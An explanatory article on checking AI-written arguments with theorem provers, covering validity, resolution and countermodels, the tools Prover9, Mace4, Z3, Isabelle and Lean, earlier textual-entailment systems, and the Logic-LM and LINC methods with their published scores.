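# Checking AI-written arguments and explanations with theorem provers

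## What does it mean to check an argument with a theorem prover?

A theorem prover is a computer program that searches for a proof of a statement from given assumptions, or checks a proof that a person or another program has written. Most work in the field has served mathematics and the verification of software and hardware. One prover, EQP, completed the proof that every Robbins algebra is Boolean, a result that Alfred Tarski and many of his students had failed to prove, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001).

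More recently, researchers have applied provers to the arguments and explanations that large language models write in ordinary English. A language model can write a fluent argument whose conclusion does not follow. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) lists invented premises, circular reasoning and errors in "if … then" reasoning among the common faults. A prover works by fixed rules and does not make these mistakes, but it cannot take English as input. A person or a model must first translate the argument into logical notation, and much of the difficulty lies in that translation.

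### Validity is not truth

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. In that case, logicians say that the premises entail the conclusion. A valid argument can have false premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example of an argument that toasters are made of gold, that everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and that toasters are therefore time-travel devices. This argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were true.

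An argument can also be invalid even when all its sentences are true. One example is "All popes reside at the Vatican; John Paul II resides at the Vatican; so John Paul II is a pope." Every sentence was true when the example was new, but the argument is invalid because the premises don't rule out that he lived there as a librarian. A prover will accept the argument about toasters and reject the one about the pope. Checking whether the premises are true requires another method.

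On the usual view, an argument's validity depends on its form, which is marked by words like "all", "not" and "or", and not on its subject matter. That form is often unclear in English. "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries" can mean that they are visiting some dignitaries or that they are dignitaries on a visit, and an argument that uses the sentence may be valid on one reading and invalid on the other. Logicians therefore work in artificial languages, in which each formula has exactly one structure.

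### An argument worked by hand

First-order logic is the most common of these languages. Its constants, such as ann, name particular things. Its predicates stand for properties and relations. For example, Promised(ann) means that Ann made a promise, and Saw(ann, ben) means that Ann saw Ben. The connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then") build larger formulas out of smaller ones. The quantifiers are ∀x ("for all x") and ∃x ("there exists an x").

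Here is a short argument in English and in logic.

- Whoever makes a promise is bound: ∀x (Promised(x) → Bound(x))
- Ann made a promise: Promised(ann)
- So Ann is bound: Bound(ann)

A human reader sees directly that this follows, but many provers work indirectly. They assume that the premises are true and the conclusion false, and look for a contradiction. If they find one, no situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false, which is what it means for the argument to be valid. In the example about Ann, the derivation takes five lines.

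1. ¬Promised(x) ∨ Bound(x) (the general premise, rewritten)
2. Promised(ann) (premise)
3. ¬Bound(ann) (the conclusion, negated)
4. ¬Promised(ann) (from 1 and 3)
5. Contradiction (from 2 and 4)

Line 1 replaces "if x promised, x is bound" with the equivalent "either x did not promise or x is bound", where x may be anyone. Line 3 rules out "Ann is bound", so line 1 leaves only "Ann did not promise", which contradicts line 2. This reasoning uses the resolution rule, which infers "p or r" from "p or q" and "not q, or r".

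The hard part for a program is choosing which lines to combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an argument with three premises that takes 21 lines if the program combines everything it can, and 8 if it always builds on its latest result. Research problems can need hundreds of thousands of steps.

### Running the argument backwards

The reverse argument keeps the premise that everyone who made a promise is bound, adds that Ann is bound, and concludes that she made a promise. One situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false is enough to show that this argument is invalid. Suppose there are only two people, Ben and Ann. Ben made a promise and is bound by it. Ann made no promise, but a court order binds her. Both premises are true in this situation, but the conclusion is false.

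Such a situation is a countermodel. Formally, it is a structure with a non-empty collection of objects (Ann and Ben), an object for each constant, and a list of the objects to which each predicate applies (Promised applies only to Ben, and Bound applies to both). Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every structure, however strange, in which all the premises are true. So a single countermodel shows that the premises don't entail the conclusion, and a reader can check it without following a proof.

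The method of contradiction rightly fails to prove the conclusion here. The premises and the negated conclusion give three lines: ¬Promised(x) ∨ Bound(x), Bound(ann) and ¬Promised(ann). No line contains the negation of anything in another, so resolution cannot combine any of them and the search ends at once.

### The programs

Four programs appear repeatedly in the research on language models. Prover9 is an automated prover for first-order logic that uses resolution and a related rule for equations. In its automatic mode, the user supplies only the formulas, according to Prover9's manual (2009). It comes with Mace4, which searches for countermodels (counterexamples), and a user can run both programs on the same problem at the same time. Both are old but still in use, and Jeffrey Machado and Larry Lesyna substantially revised them in March 2026, according to Prover9's home page.

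Z3, from Microsoft Research, is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which tries to determine whether a set of formulas can all be true together. *Z3*, the paper that introduced it, describes how it combines logic with built-in theories of arithmetic and of data structures such as arrays. Its support for arithmetic makes it useful for arguments that involve numbers.

Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a program in which a user builds a proof step by step while a small trusted core checks each step. Its language, higher-order logic, allows quantification over properties as well as objects. Its Sledgehammer component automates some of the work by picking out relevant lemmas, calling automatic provers on the goal and returning a proof script that Isabelle can check. Sledgehammer's translations for those outside provers are not fully reliable, but this does no harm because Isabelle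 checks the proof. As Paulson wrote in *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer* (2012), the output "cannot be trusted, but it does not need to be trusted". Lean is another proof assistant, popular among mathematicians. A person or a model writes the proof, and Lean's core accepts it only if every step is correct.

### What the verdicts mean

A system that puts a question to a prover usually reports one of three verdicts. "Proved" means that the premises entail the conclusion. "Disproved" means that they entail its negation. "Neither" means that they leave the matter open. To tell these apart, the system can run the prover twice, once on the premises with the negated conclusion and once on the premises with the conclusion itself. A contradiction in the run with the negated conclusion gives "proved", and a contradiction in the other run gives "disproved". (If both runs end in contradiction,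 the premises contradict each other. They then entail anything whatever, and the proof is worthless as support for the conclusion.)

An example is the claim that Ann made a promise. If the premises are that whoever makes a promise is bound and that Ann is not bound, the verdict is "disproved". If the second premise is instead that Ann is bound, the verdict is "neither", because she may or may not have made a promise. An argument for the claim would be invalid in both cases, but someone who wants to fix it will want to know whether the premises contradict the claim or leave it open.

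A fourth possible outcome is that the program runs out of time or memory, which does not mean the argument has failed. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order argument, whether it is valid. If the premises and the negated conclusion are inconsistent, resolution will eventually derive the contradiction. If they are consistent, the search may never end, according to the course notes for Temple University's *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence*. Logicians therefore call first-order validity semi-decidable.

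A search can go on forever. Suppose the objects are promises, and take two premises: every promise has an earlier one, and if one promise is earlier than a second, and the second is earlier than a third, then the first is earlier than the third. Someone concludes that some promise is earlier than itself. This does not follow, because both premises hold for a series of promises, one a day, that stretches back without a beginning, and no promise in that series is earlier than itself. Any countermodel must be infinite, because anyone who keeps stepping back through a finite collection must eventually return to a promise already visited, and that promise is then earlier than itself. Mace4 searches only finite structures, starting with two objects and working upwards, so it will never find a countermodel. A resolution prover, meanwhile, can keep deriving facts about earlier and earlier promises.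 If both programs run out of time, the user cannot tell whether the conclusion does not follow or has a proof that takes longer to find.

Many everyday arguments are simpler than this. The argument about Ann doesn't keep introducing new objects forever, so a program can always determine whether its conclusion follows.

Well-designed programs report these outcomes separately. Prover9's manual lists one exit code for a proof, another for a search that ran out of steps to try, and others for exceeding a time or memory limit. Even an exhausted search shows that an argument is invalid only if the search method is complete, meaning that it would find a contradiction if there were one. Some methods give up completeness for speed. According to the tutorial *Z3 API in Python*, Z3 returns "unsat" if the formulas cannot all be true together, "sat" if they can, and "unknown" if it fails to solve the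 problem. If the formulas are the premises and the negated conclusion, "unsat" therefore means that the argument is valid. Clark and Katz use Z3 to test translations, with a default limit of three seconds per check, and never reject a formula because the result is "unknown".

The word "unknown" can be misread because some test sets for language models use it as the correct answer when the premises neither prove nor disprove a claim, which is called "neither" here. Z3 returns "unknown" when it fails to reach an answer, whether or not the premises settle the claim.

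### What the prover guarantees

*LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three steps: a language model translates the problem into symbols, a solver reasons with the symbols, and an interpreter turns the result back into English. The solver handles only the reasoning, which Pan and colleagues claim is faithful as long as the translation is correct.

Suppose that a model translates "whoever makes a promise is bound" backwards, as ∀x (Bound(x) → Promised(x)). Given that Ann is bound, the prover will then prove that she made a promise. The proof is valid, but the formula doesn't match the English. Errors can also occur when the prover's result is reported. A fixed rule is enough to turn "entailed" into "true", but in one of Pan and colleagues' examples the solver returns a list that assigns 1 to a convertible, 2 to a tractor and 3 to a minivan, and the interpreter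 has to infer that the convertible is the oldest. A system that reports a timeout as "the conclusion does not follow" makes a reporting error, even if the translation and the prover are both correct.

A theorem prover's check guarantees that the reasoning is valid only if the program has no relevant bugs. Proof assistants reduce this worry because only a small core of their code has to be trusted. In any case, bugs are a much smaller worry than errors in translating the argument into formal language.

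### Three uses of a prover

Researchers use provers in three ways, and success means something different in each.

A theorem prover can be used to answer a question from a set of premises. A language model translates the premises and the question into formal logic, and the prover's result becomes the answer. Pan and colleagues built their system for this purpose, and one can score it by counting its correct answers.

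A prover can also check an argument that a model has already written, by testing whether the conclusion follows from the premises. This is closer to what a reader of AI-written arguments needs, but a negative result is harder to interpret. "Juan is a bachelor, so he is not married" fails the test because nothing in the prover's input connects the predicates Bachelor and Married. Few people would call the reasoning bad, but it leaves out a bridging premise, an unstated assumption that the argument needs before its conclusion follows. Here, the missing premise is that no bachelor is married.

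A prover can also guide a repair. The system returns the error message, the failed step or the countermodel to the model, which revises its formulas or its argument and tries again. For Juan, the obvious repair is to add the missing premise, which nobody will dispute. The reversed argument about Ann is just as easy to repair. The countermodel contains someone who is bound without having promised, so the model adds the premise that only those who make promises are bound. The prover will now accept the argument, but the premise that made it valid is false, because a court order can bind someone who has promised nothing.

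## How did provers judge everyday language before language models?

Long before language models, computational linguists built programs that translated English into logic and passed the result to a prover. The usual task was recognizing textual entailment (RTE), now more often called natural-language inference (NLI), in which the program must decide whether a short text entails a second sentence, the hypothesis. The linguists wrote the translation rules largely by hand, so they could often trace a wrong verdict to a particular rule, or a missing verdict to a fact the program lacked.

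### Three test sets

FraCaS, from 1996, is the oldest of the main test sets. Its 346 problems read like exercises from a semantics textbook and need little knowledge of the world. They fall into nine sections on topics such as quantifiers, ellipsis and comparatives. In one problem, the premise is "No delegate finished the report", the hypothesis is "Some delegate finished the report on time", and the right answer is "no". The other possible answers are "yes" and "unknown", where "unknown" means that the premises don't settle whether the hypothesis is true. Haruta and colleagues (2022) count FraCaS among the origins of today's NLI benchmarks.

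The RTE challenges were a series of competitions, beginning in 2004–05, in which programs judged whether a text entailed a hypothesis. Many of the texts came from the news. A pair counted as an entailment if a person who read the text would most likely infer the hypothesis, a much looser standard than the validity that a prover checks. The first challenge had 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing. Half of the pairs were entailments, so a program that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

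People did not always agree about the looser standard either. The organisers of the first challenge dropped a third of the original pairs because of disagreements. Bos and Markert (2006), in *Recognising Textual Entailment with Robust Logical Inference*, report that one of them independently labelled the 800 test pairs and agreed with the official labels on 95%. She rejected one official entailment because she did not know that Beiji is in the north of Iraq.

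SICK, from 2014, has about 10,000 pairs of short sentences based on captions of pictures and videos. The dataset was designed to leave out names and encyclopedic facts, so that the answers would depend on sentence structure and ordinary word meanings.

### From a sentence to a proof

Johan Bos and Katja Markert entered the first RTE challenge with a system that handled every step from English to a proof. Its successes included a pair with the text "Crude oil prices soared to record levels" and the hypothesis "Crude oil prices rise".

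A parser first works out the grammar of each sentence using combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which gives each word a category that determines what it can combine with. "Soared", for instance, needs a subject on its left to make a sentence. Each category comes with a small piece of logic, and when two words combine, their pieces of logic combine too.

The outcome is a discourse representation structure, which linguists draw as a box. The top of the box lists the things and events in the sentence, and the lower part lists the conditions on them. This format makes it easier to work out what a pronoun refers to. No efficient prover works on boxes directly, so fixed rules turn each box into a first-order formula. Everything at the top gets a "there exists", and "and" joins the conditions. Without the crude oil and the record levels, the two formulas are:

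- Text: ∃e ∃x (Price(x) ∧ Soar(e) ∧ Agent(e, x))
- Hypothesis: ∃e ∃x (Price(x) ∧ Rise(e) ∧ Agent(e, x))

The variable e stands for an event, here a soaring or a rising. Nothing in the two formulas connects Soar with Rise, so the system adds an axiom, ∀e (Soar(e) → Rise(e)). It generates such axioms from WordNet, a lexical database that records when one word's meaning is narrower than another's. Bos and Markert wrote a dozen more axioms by hand, for example that whatever is in a place is also in any place that contains it. They also compiled geographical axioms from the CIA's *World Factbook*, such as that Paris is in France.

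The prover Vampire then tries to prove that the text implies the hypothesis, while the model builder Paradox searches for a finite countermodel. They run side by side, as Prover9 and Mace4 can, and when either one succeeds, the other can stop. The system also uses Vampire to test whether the text and the hypothesis contradict each other.

Bos kept developing this system over the following years. His program Boxer builds the boxes. *Wide-Coverage Semantic Analysis with Boxer* reports that Boxer and its parser produced an analysis for more than 95% of newswire text. Nutcracker is the complete entailment system built around Boxer. *Is there a place for logic in recognizing textual entailment?* (Bos, 2014) describes two safeguards in Nutcracker.

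As a safeguard, Nutcracker checks the text for contradictions. Suppose the text is "A fan is a useful instrument" and the program takes "fan" to mean an admirer. WordNet supplies the axiom that no person is an instrument, which contradicts the text. Every hypothesis follows from a contradiction, so Nutcracker returns "unknown".

The other safeguard keeps the translation of a sentence such as "John thinks that Mary smokes" from including the claim that Mary smokes. Nutcracker gives every predicate an extra place for the situation in which it holds, so Mary smokes in the situation John has in mind, which need not be the actual one. For verbs like "know", an extra axiom makes the two situations the same, because nobody can know that Mary smokes unless she does.

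### How many pairs the prover proved

In the first challenge, the system produced formulas for 774 of the 800 test pairs, and Vampire found 30 proofs. Of these, 23 were for pairs officially labelled "entailment", so the precision (the share of positive verdicts that are correct) was 77%. The test set contained 400 entailments, so the prover found about 6% of them. If every pair without a proof counted as "not entailed", the accuracy was 52.0%, not significantly better than giving the same answer every time. A much simpler method that mostly counted shared words reached 56.9%.

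Bos and Markert examined all seven wrong proofs and found that Vampire was not at fault in any of them. One text said that Polish farmers worry about their future if Poland joins the European Union. The translation lost the "if", so the system proved that Poland joins. It also proved that Einstein was president of Israel because the text said he had been invited to be, and that Lyon was the capital of France because the text called it the country's gastronomic capital. In two other cases, the system treated the first president to do something as the first president.

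Two of the 23 "correct" proofs also look doubtful. In one, Yasir Arafat agrees to appoint a minister in the text and nominates one in the hypothesis. In the other, the text says that people settled the site of Jakarta "perhaps as early as the 5th century AD", and the hypothesis omits "perhaps". Bos and Markert thought that the official labels were wrong in both cases, which would mean that an error in the translation happened to match an error in the label. By their judgement, 21 of the 30 proofs were right, or 70%.

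For the second challenge, Bos and Markert increased the number of handwritten rules to 115. One stated that if x is the wife of y, then x is married to y, which let the system conclude from "Valerie Plame, wife of the former ambassador Joseph Wilson" that the two were married. The results barely changed. *When logical inference helps determining textual entailment (and when it doesn’t)* reports 29 proofs in 800 pairs, of which 22 were correct and 10 needed background knowledge. The submission without any logic scored 61.6%, and the one with logic scored 60.6%. Logic didn't improve the score partly because the prover mostly succeeded on pairs in which text and hypothesis shared nearly all their words, and the word-counting method already got those right.

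### A pair that fails for want of an axiom

One pair from the second challenge concerns the skier Alberto Tomba. The text describes him as a sensation in ski racing who captured two gold medals at the Calgary Olympics. The hypothesis is "Alberto Tomba won a ski race". Any reader would accept it, and the official label is "yes". A simplified translation looks like this:

- Text: Captured(tomba, m) ∧ GoldMedal(m)
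- Hypothesis: ∃r (SkiRace(r) ∧ Won(tomba, r))

The prover finds no contradiction between the text and the negated hypothesis, because neither SkiRace nor Won appears in the text's formula. In a simple countermodel, Tomba has his medals and there are no races.

Bos and Markert attributed the failure to one missing piece of knowledge, that whoever captures a gold medal must have won a race. As an axiom, this would be ∀x ∀m (Captured(x, m) ∧ GoldMedal(m) → ∃r (Race(r) ∧ Won(x, r))). This axiom isn't quite enough, because it yields only a race and the hypothesis requires a ski race. It is also false, because Olympic figure skaters win gold medals without racing. Readers fill in the missing knowledge without noticing, but a prover would need a true axiom about medals in racing sports and a translation of the text that records that Tomba won his medals in ski racing.

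To give a verdict without the axiom, Bos and Markert used the model builder to look for the smallest situation in which the text was true, and then the smallest in which the hypothesis was true as well. For Tomba, the first had 15 objects and the second 16. When the hypothesis adds so little, it probably follows, so the system could guess "yes". In the first challenge, this method and the prover together caught 73.5% of the entailments, though hardly any of the system's answers rested on a proof. Overall accuracy was 56.2%, which, combined with the 73.5%, implies that about 45% of the "yes" verdicts were wrong.

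### Designs that stay closer to the sentence

Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning's system, NatLog, reasons directly about the words of a sentence instead of translating them into first-order logic. This approach, called natural logic, is based on the fact that some positions in a sentence allow a broader term to replace a narrower one, while others allow only the reverse. For example, "She wore a shirt" entails "She wore clothes". "Without" reverses the direction, so "without clothes" entails "without a shirt". "Nobody" reverses it again, so "Nobody can enter without a shirt" entails "Nobody can enter without clothes".

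NatLog finds a series of small edits that turn the text into the hypothesis. For each edit, a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples predicts which of seven relations links the old and new wording, such as equivalent, narrower, broader or incompatible. The system then calculates how the surrounding words change that relation and combines the results of all the edits into one verdict.

MacCartney and Manning published the first scores for any system on FraCaS. They left out the problems with more than one premise, about 44% of the set, along with a few defective ones, and kept 183. Always answering "yes" would score 55.7% on these. Their system, NatLog, scored 59.6% in *Natural Logic for Textual Inference* (MacCartney and Manning, 2007) and 70.5% in *Modeling Semantic Containment and Exclusion in Natural Language Inference* (MacCartney and Manning, 2008). The later version got 43 of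 the 44 quantifier problems right but only 24% of those on ellipsis, which MacCartney and Manning did not try to model. They had developed the system with FraCaS in mind, so these are not scores on unseen problems.

The omission of problems with several premises matters a good deal for checking arguments, because most arguments worth checking have at least two premises, and a method that edits one sentence into another has no obvious way to combine them. Natural logic also misses some simple equivalences, such as the one between "Not all birds fly" and "Some birds don't fly".

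Other researchers kept the translation but chose a richer logic. First-order logic cannot express "most", for example, because "most boats leak" compares the number of boats that leak with the number that don't, but higher-order logic can express it. *ccg2lambda* (Martínez-Gómez, Mineshima and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool that builds higher-order formulas from the bottom of the parse tree upwards, using templates for the meanings of words and constructions. Coq, a proof assistant like Isabelle and Lean, then handles the proof. *Determining Semantic Textual Similarity* (2017), which builds on the same tool, says that people write the templates by hand and that the tool runs two parsers for robustness. *Higher-order logical inference with compositional semantics* (Mineshima, Martínez-Gómez and colleagues, 2015) had already tested the underlying approach on FraCaS, and the group reported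 that it was faster and more accurate than Boxer and Nutcracker.

LangPro, by Lasha Abzianidze, combines natural logic with a theorem prover. It uses the tableau method, which starts by assuming that an argument fails, then breaks the sentences into simpler ones until every possibility ends in a contradiction or one stays open. In the FraCaS problem about the delegates, the prover tests whether the two sentences conflict by assuming that both are true. Then some delegate, d, finished the report on time, so d finished the report. But no delegate finished the report, so d did not. The only possibility ends in a contradiction, so the answer is "no".

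LangPro's formulas look much like the English phrases they come from, so sentences need less translation than in Nutcracker. A tableau can start from several sentences at once, so the method handles multiple premises without difficulty. Abzianidze reports accuracy comparable to that of the best systems of the time and "almost perfect precision". The system's verdicts were reliable enough to reveal doubtful labels in the test data.

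### Were these systems precise, and did they lack knowledge?

Surveys of this work usually describe the systems as precise but able to settle few cases, and attribute the gaps to missing knowledge. We can use the counts for Bos's provers and for NatLog to test whether the systems were precise and whether they settled few cases.

| System | Test set | Pairs | Judged entailed | Share of those correct |
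|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bos and Markert's prover | RTE-1 | 800 | 30 | 77% |
| Bos and Markert's prover | RTE-2 | 800 | 29 | 76% |
| Nutcracker, no added axioms | RTE-2 and RTE-3 | 3,200 | 61 | 89% |
| NatLog | RTE-3 | 800 | 211 | 70% |
| NatLog | FraCaS, one premise | 183 | 75 | 89% |

The provers settled few cases, and calling them precise is generous. In the first two challenges, nearly a quarter of their proofs were wrong according to the official labels, although a proof from a correct translation should never be wrong. LangPro did much better, but on short, plain sentences. Precision probably depended a lot on how hard the sentences were to translate.

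Researchers have disputed the cause of the gaps. MacCartney and Manning blamed translation because, in their view, systems based on first-order logic fail on idioms, tense, causality, belief and much else that is hard to put into formulas. Bos disagreed, pointing out that his tools produced a formula for nearly 98% of the RTE examples. He argued that the bottleneck was "the lack of a systematic way to produce relevant background knowledge".

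He showed that adding knowledge led to more proofs with little loss of precision, as his explanation predicts. WordNet axioms gave Nutcracker 12 extra proofs, 11 of them correct. WordNet together with axioms for verbs like "know" and "say" gave it 21, with 18 correct. Axioms learned automatically from the entailments in the test collections gave it 52, with 46 correct. But the gains were small. Even if none of these extra proofs overlap, the total is 146 proofs in 3,200 pairs, less than 5%. A large amount of knowledge was also not enough by itself, since the geographical axioms in the first challenge led to no proofs on the test set.

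The 98% figure doesn't settle the matter either, because it counts every example for which the tools produced a formula, right or wrong. Bos acknowledged that there was no collection of correct formulas to compare them with. Nobody knows how many of the unproved pairs were translated well and lacked only an axiom. Missing knowledge seems to have blocked many proofs on news text, and mistranslation seems to have produced most of the false proofs. *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?* (Clark, 2018), a note from 2010, works through about 20 pairs to see what a reader has to know. Clark conceded that methods built on such knowledge had not done well in the competitions.

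Another reason not to extend Bos's verdict to other kinds of argument is that he never came across an RTE pair in which the scope of the quantifiers mattered, and in philosophy it often does. "Every event has a cause" can mean that each event has some cause or other, or that all events share a single cause, and inferring the second from the first is a well-known fallacy. A translator that always picked the wrong reading could do well on news stories but misrepresent an argument that depends on this distinction.

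Some of the added knowledge was also not strictly true. In one pair, the authorities say that a woman is in stable condition, and the hypothesis is that she is. Nutcracker proves this with an axiom that whatever someone says is true. Bos knew that people lie, but the newspaper examples were nearly always labelled as if what people said was true. The axiom is a bridging premise chosen because it gives the expected answers, and anyone who relies on the proof also relies on that premise.

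### What a language model changes

A language model removes much of the labour that limited these systems. It can translate sentences that no handwritten grammar covers, and it can usually distinguish a gastronomic capital from a seat of government. It can also write the missing axiom about Tomba's medals when asked, which solves much of Bos's problem of producing relevant knowledge.

But a language model could easily propose the false version about gold medals and races, which would be no better than the false premise that repaired the argument about Ann. The older systems usually failed to find a proof when they lacked an axiom, whereas a language model may supply a false one, so the user has to check what it added.

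A language model's translation can still be wrong, and its errors are harder to trace. Boxer applied fixed rules, so the same parse always gave the same formula, and Bos and Markert could trace the false claim about Poland to the way their system handled "if". A language model has no such rule to inspect, and it may translate the same sentence differently another time. This is one reason to use handwritten grammars again to check a model's translations, as Clark and Katz do in *FOL-Proof*. First-order logic also has the same limits whether a language model or a rule-based system writes the formulas.

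## How do Logic-LM and LINC answer questions with a prover?

Logic-LM and LINC (both 2023) answer questions about a set of premises by having a language model translate the premises and question into a formal language for a solver. Researchers still compare new methods with them. *Prove What You Can* (2026), for example, does so using newer models. The original scores come from 2023 models, mainly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were much worse at reasoning on their own than current models are.

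### Logic-LM's four languages

Pan and colleagues gave Logic-LM four formal languages, each with its own solver, because different kinds of problem suit different solvers. They tested it on five sets of questions.

The simplest language has only facts, "if … then" rules and a query. Its solver, Pyke, applies the rules to known facts to get new facts, or works backwards from the query to the facts that would establish it. Logic-LM uses Pyke for two computer-generated test sets. PrOntoQA is about invented categories ("Each jompus is fruity"), and ProofWriter has short sentences such as "The cow is blue".

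For FOLIO, a test set that experts wrote in more natural English, the language is first-order logic and the solver is Prover9.

The problems in LogicalDeduction involve working out the order of a set of objects from clues. For each problem, the model lists the objects, the positions each can take and the constraints on them. If five books stand on a shelf, each book's position is a number from 1 to 5, and "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes blue_book > yellow_book. A program called python-constraint then finds every arrangement that satisfies the constraints.

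The last test set, AR-LSAT, consists of scheduling and assignment puzzles from the American law school admission test. The model writes these as constraints for Z3.

In each case the model receives a description of the language, a few worked examples and the new problem. The examples put each formula next to the sentence it translates, which encourages the model to work through the problem one sentence at a time. Fixed rules then turn the solver's output into an answer. For the ordering puzzles, the system looks up each option in the list of possible arrangements, and for AR-LSAT it tries to prove each option separately.

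Logic-LM needs the user to choose the formal language for a problem. Pan and colleagues chose one for each test set in advance, and someone with an argument in ordinary prose would have to choose one before using Logic-LM.

### What an error message reveals

When a solver cannot read a formula, Logic-LM can send the error message back to the model, along with the faulty formulas and examples of common mistakes and their corrections. It repeats this until the formulas run or it reaches a limit on attempts.

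One FOLIO problem includes the statement that Subway has a rating greater than 9 or is popular with local residents. GPT-4 translated the first part as Rating(subway, y) ∧ y > 9. This formula is malformed because no quantifier introduces y and Logic-LM's version of first-order logic has no "greater than" sign. A single predicate, GreaterThanNine(subway), would have been enough.

Other mistakes produce no error message. In one puzzle about the finishing order of five golfers, Dan finished above Eve. First place is number 1, so "above" means a smaller number and the constraint should be Dan < Eve, but GPT-4 wrote Dan > Eve.

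With the right constraint, only one order is possible: Rob, Dan, Eve, Amy, Eli. With the wrong one, Eve comes first and Dan second, and the other three can finish in three ways:

- Amy, Eli, Rob
- Amy, Rob, Eli
- Rob, Amy, Eli

The solver finds these orders, so it reports no error. But the correct answer is that Eve finished third, and she isn't third in any of them.

The scores show the same limit. With GPT-4 on FOLIO, revision raised the share of problems whose formulas ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy on the problems that ran fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. With GPT-3.5, that accuracy rose from 61.8% to 64.3%. On PrOntoQA, all of GPT-4's translations ran at the first attempt, so there were no error messages to guide revision, yet 16.8% of the answers were wrong. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding a separate module that judges whether a formula is correct.

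### How large were the gains?

Pan and colleagues report that Logic-LM improved on direct answers by 39.2% and on chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step in ordinary language, by 18.4%. These are relative gains, not percentage points. Their results for chain of thought and for Logic-LM without any revision of the formulas are as follows.

| Test set | Solver | ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
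|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Pyke | 67.8 → 61.0 | 83.0 → 85.0 | 98.8 → 83.2 |
| ProofWriter | Pyke | 49.2 → 58.3 | 48.3 → 71.5 | 68.1 → 79.7 |
| FOLIO | Prover9 | 57.4 → 62.7 | 57.8 → 61.3 | 70.6 → 78.9 |
| LogicalDeduction | python-constraint | 42.3 → 65.7 | 48.3 → 62.0 | 75.3 → 87.6 |
| AR-LSAT | Z3 | 17.3 → 26.4 | 22.5 → 25.5 | 35.1 → 43.0 |

Dividing each gain by the score it started from, and averaging over all 15 combinations of model and test set, gives exactly 39.2% and 18.4%. The average gains in points are 16.9 over direct answers and 7.3 over chain of thought. (Pan and colleagues at one point attribute the 39.2% to GPT-3.5 alone, but for that model the relative gain is about 47%.)

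A relative gain looks larger when the starting score is low. On AR-LSAT, ChatGPT scored 17.3% with chain of thought and 26.4% with Logic-LM, a gain of 9 points, or 53% in relative terms. But the questions have five options, so the chain-of-thought score was below the 20% expected from random guessing.

Logic-LM's scores also include some answers that no solver produced, because it used the model's chain-of-thought answer when the formulas did not run. On AR-LSAT with GPT-4, the published percentages imply that the formulas ran for 75 of the 230 questions and gave 45 right answers. Logic-LM got 99 right overall, so more than half of its correct answers came from chain of thought.

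Logic-LM did worse than chain of thought on PrOntoQA with two of the three models, and with GPT-4 it scored more than 15 points lower. Pan and colleagues point out that PrOntoQA suits chain of thought because its questions need only a series of forward steps from known facts. That explains chain of thought's high score, but it doesn't explain why Logic-LM, which uses a solver, got one question in six wrong with GPT-4.

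Pyke may be part of the reason. In *LeanReasoner*, Jiang, Fonseca and Cohen (2024) ran Logic-LM on 100 ProofWriter problems and checked the translations by hand. They judged 98 translations correct, but Logic-LM answered only 74 questions correctly. They blamed Pyke, which had trouble when there were several possible lines of reasoning and some were circular. Logic-LM also uses Pyke for PrOntoQA, so its results there may have suffered in the same way. On 40 problems from FOLIO, where the English is harder, only 65% of the translations were correct.

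This qualifies the claim that Logic-LM's reasoning is faithful whenever the translation is right. A solver can apply its rules correctly and still miss a conclusion that follows from the premises, in which case the system answers "unknown" instead of "true".

### LINC's ten translations

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used first-order logic and Prover9 for every problem. The system asks the model for ten translations of the same problem, with some randomness so that they differ, and runs Prover9 on each. It discards translations that Prover9 cannot read, without sending error messages back to the model, and answers with the most common verdict among the rest. If two translations fail, five give "true" and three give "uncertain" (LINC's word for "neither"), LINC answers "true".

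Voting works well when errors are scattered across attempts. Syntax errors affected 38% of the translations by StarCoder+, a small open model, 24% of those by GPT-3.5 and 13% of those by GPT-4, so at least one of ten attempts will usually run. LINC's accuracy on FOLIO rose with the number of votes, especially for the weaker models, but voting did not improve the accuracy of chain of thought.

But GPT-4 sometimes repeats the same error across translations. On two of the FOLIO problems, all ten translations failed because the model had used the same symbol in incompatible ways. If its syntax errors fell at random, all ten would fail together less than once in a hundred million problems. A model can also leave out the same fact in every translation, an error Prover9 cannot detect, and then the vote will be unanimous and wrong. Agreement among ten translations by one model is therefore weak evidence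 that any of them is faithful.

### Is it the logic or the prover that helps?

Writing an argument in logic might help a model even without a prover, by making it state each premise precisely. To test this, Olausson and colleagues included a baseline called Scratchpad, in which the model writes the formulas, as in LINC, but then gives the verdict itself. Any advantage of LINC over Scratchpad must come from Prover9.

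Scratchpad did no better than asking the model for the answer directly. With StarCoder+ on FOLIO, neither method beat a program that always answers "uncertain". In these tests, writing formulas helped only when a prover reasoned with them.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment in *SatLM*, with a slightly different result. They tested a system that translates problems for Z3, using arithmetic word problems that require several equations. Their model scored 46.5% with ordinary chain of thought. When it wrote the equations first and then solved them step by step in English, it scored 54.5%, and when Z3 solved them it scored 69.4%. When the model had to answer immediately after writing the equations, as in Scratchpad, it scored only 26.6%. Writing formulas can therefore help a model that then reasons through them, but adding the solver raised the score more.

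### LINC's scores

On FOLIO, LINC's advantage disappeared as the models became stronger. StarCoder+ scored 56.0% with LINC and 41.8% with chain of thought. GPT-3.5 scored 62.6% with LINC and 54.9% with the best of the other methods. GPT-4 scored 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% with chain of thought, a difference of five questions out of the 182 that remained after Olausson and colleagues dropped 22 with errors. This difference doesn't show that either method is better, because two equally good methods would differ by at least this much more than half the time (p = 0.58).

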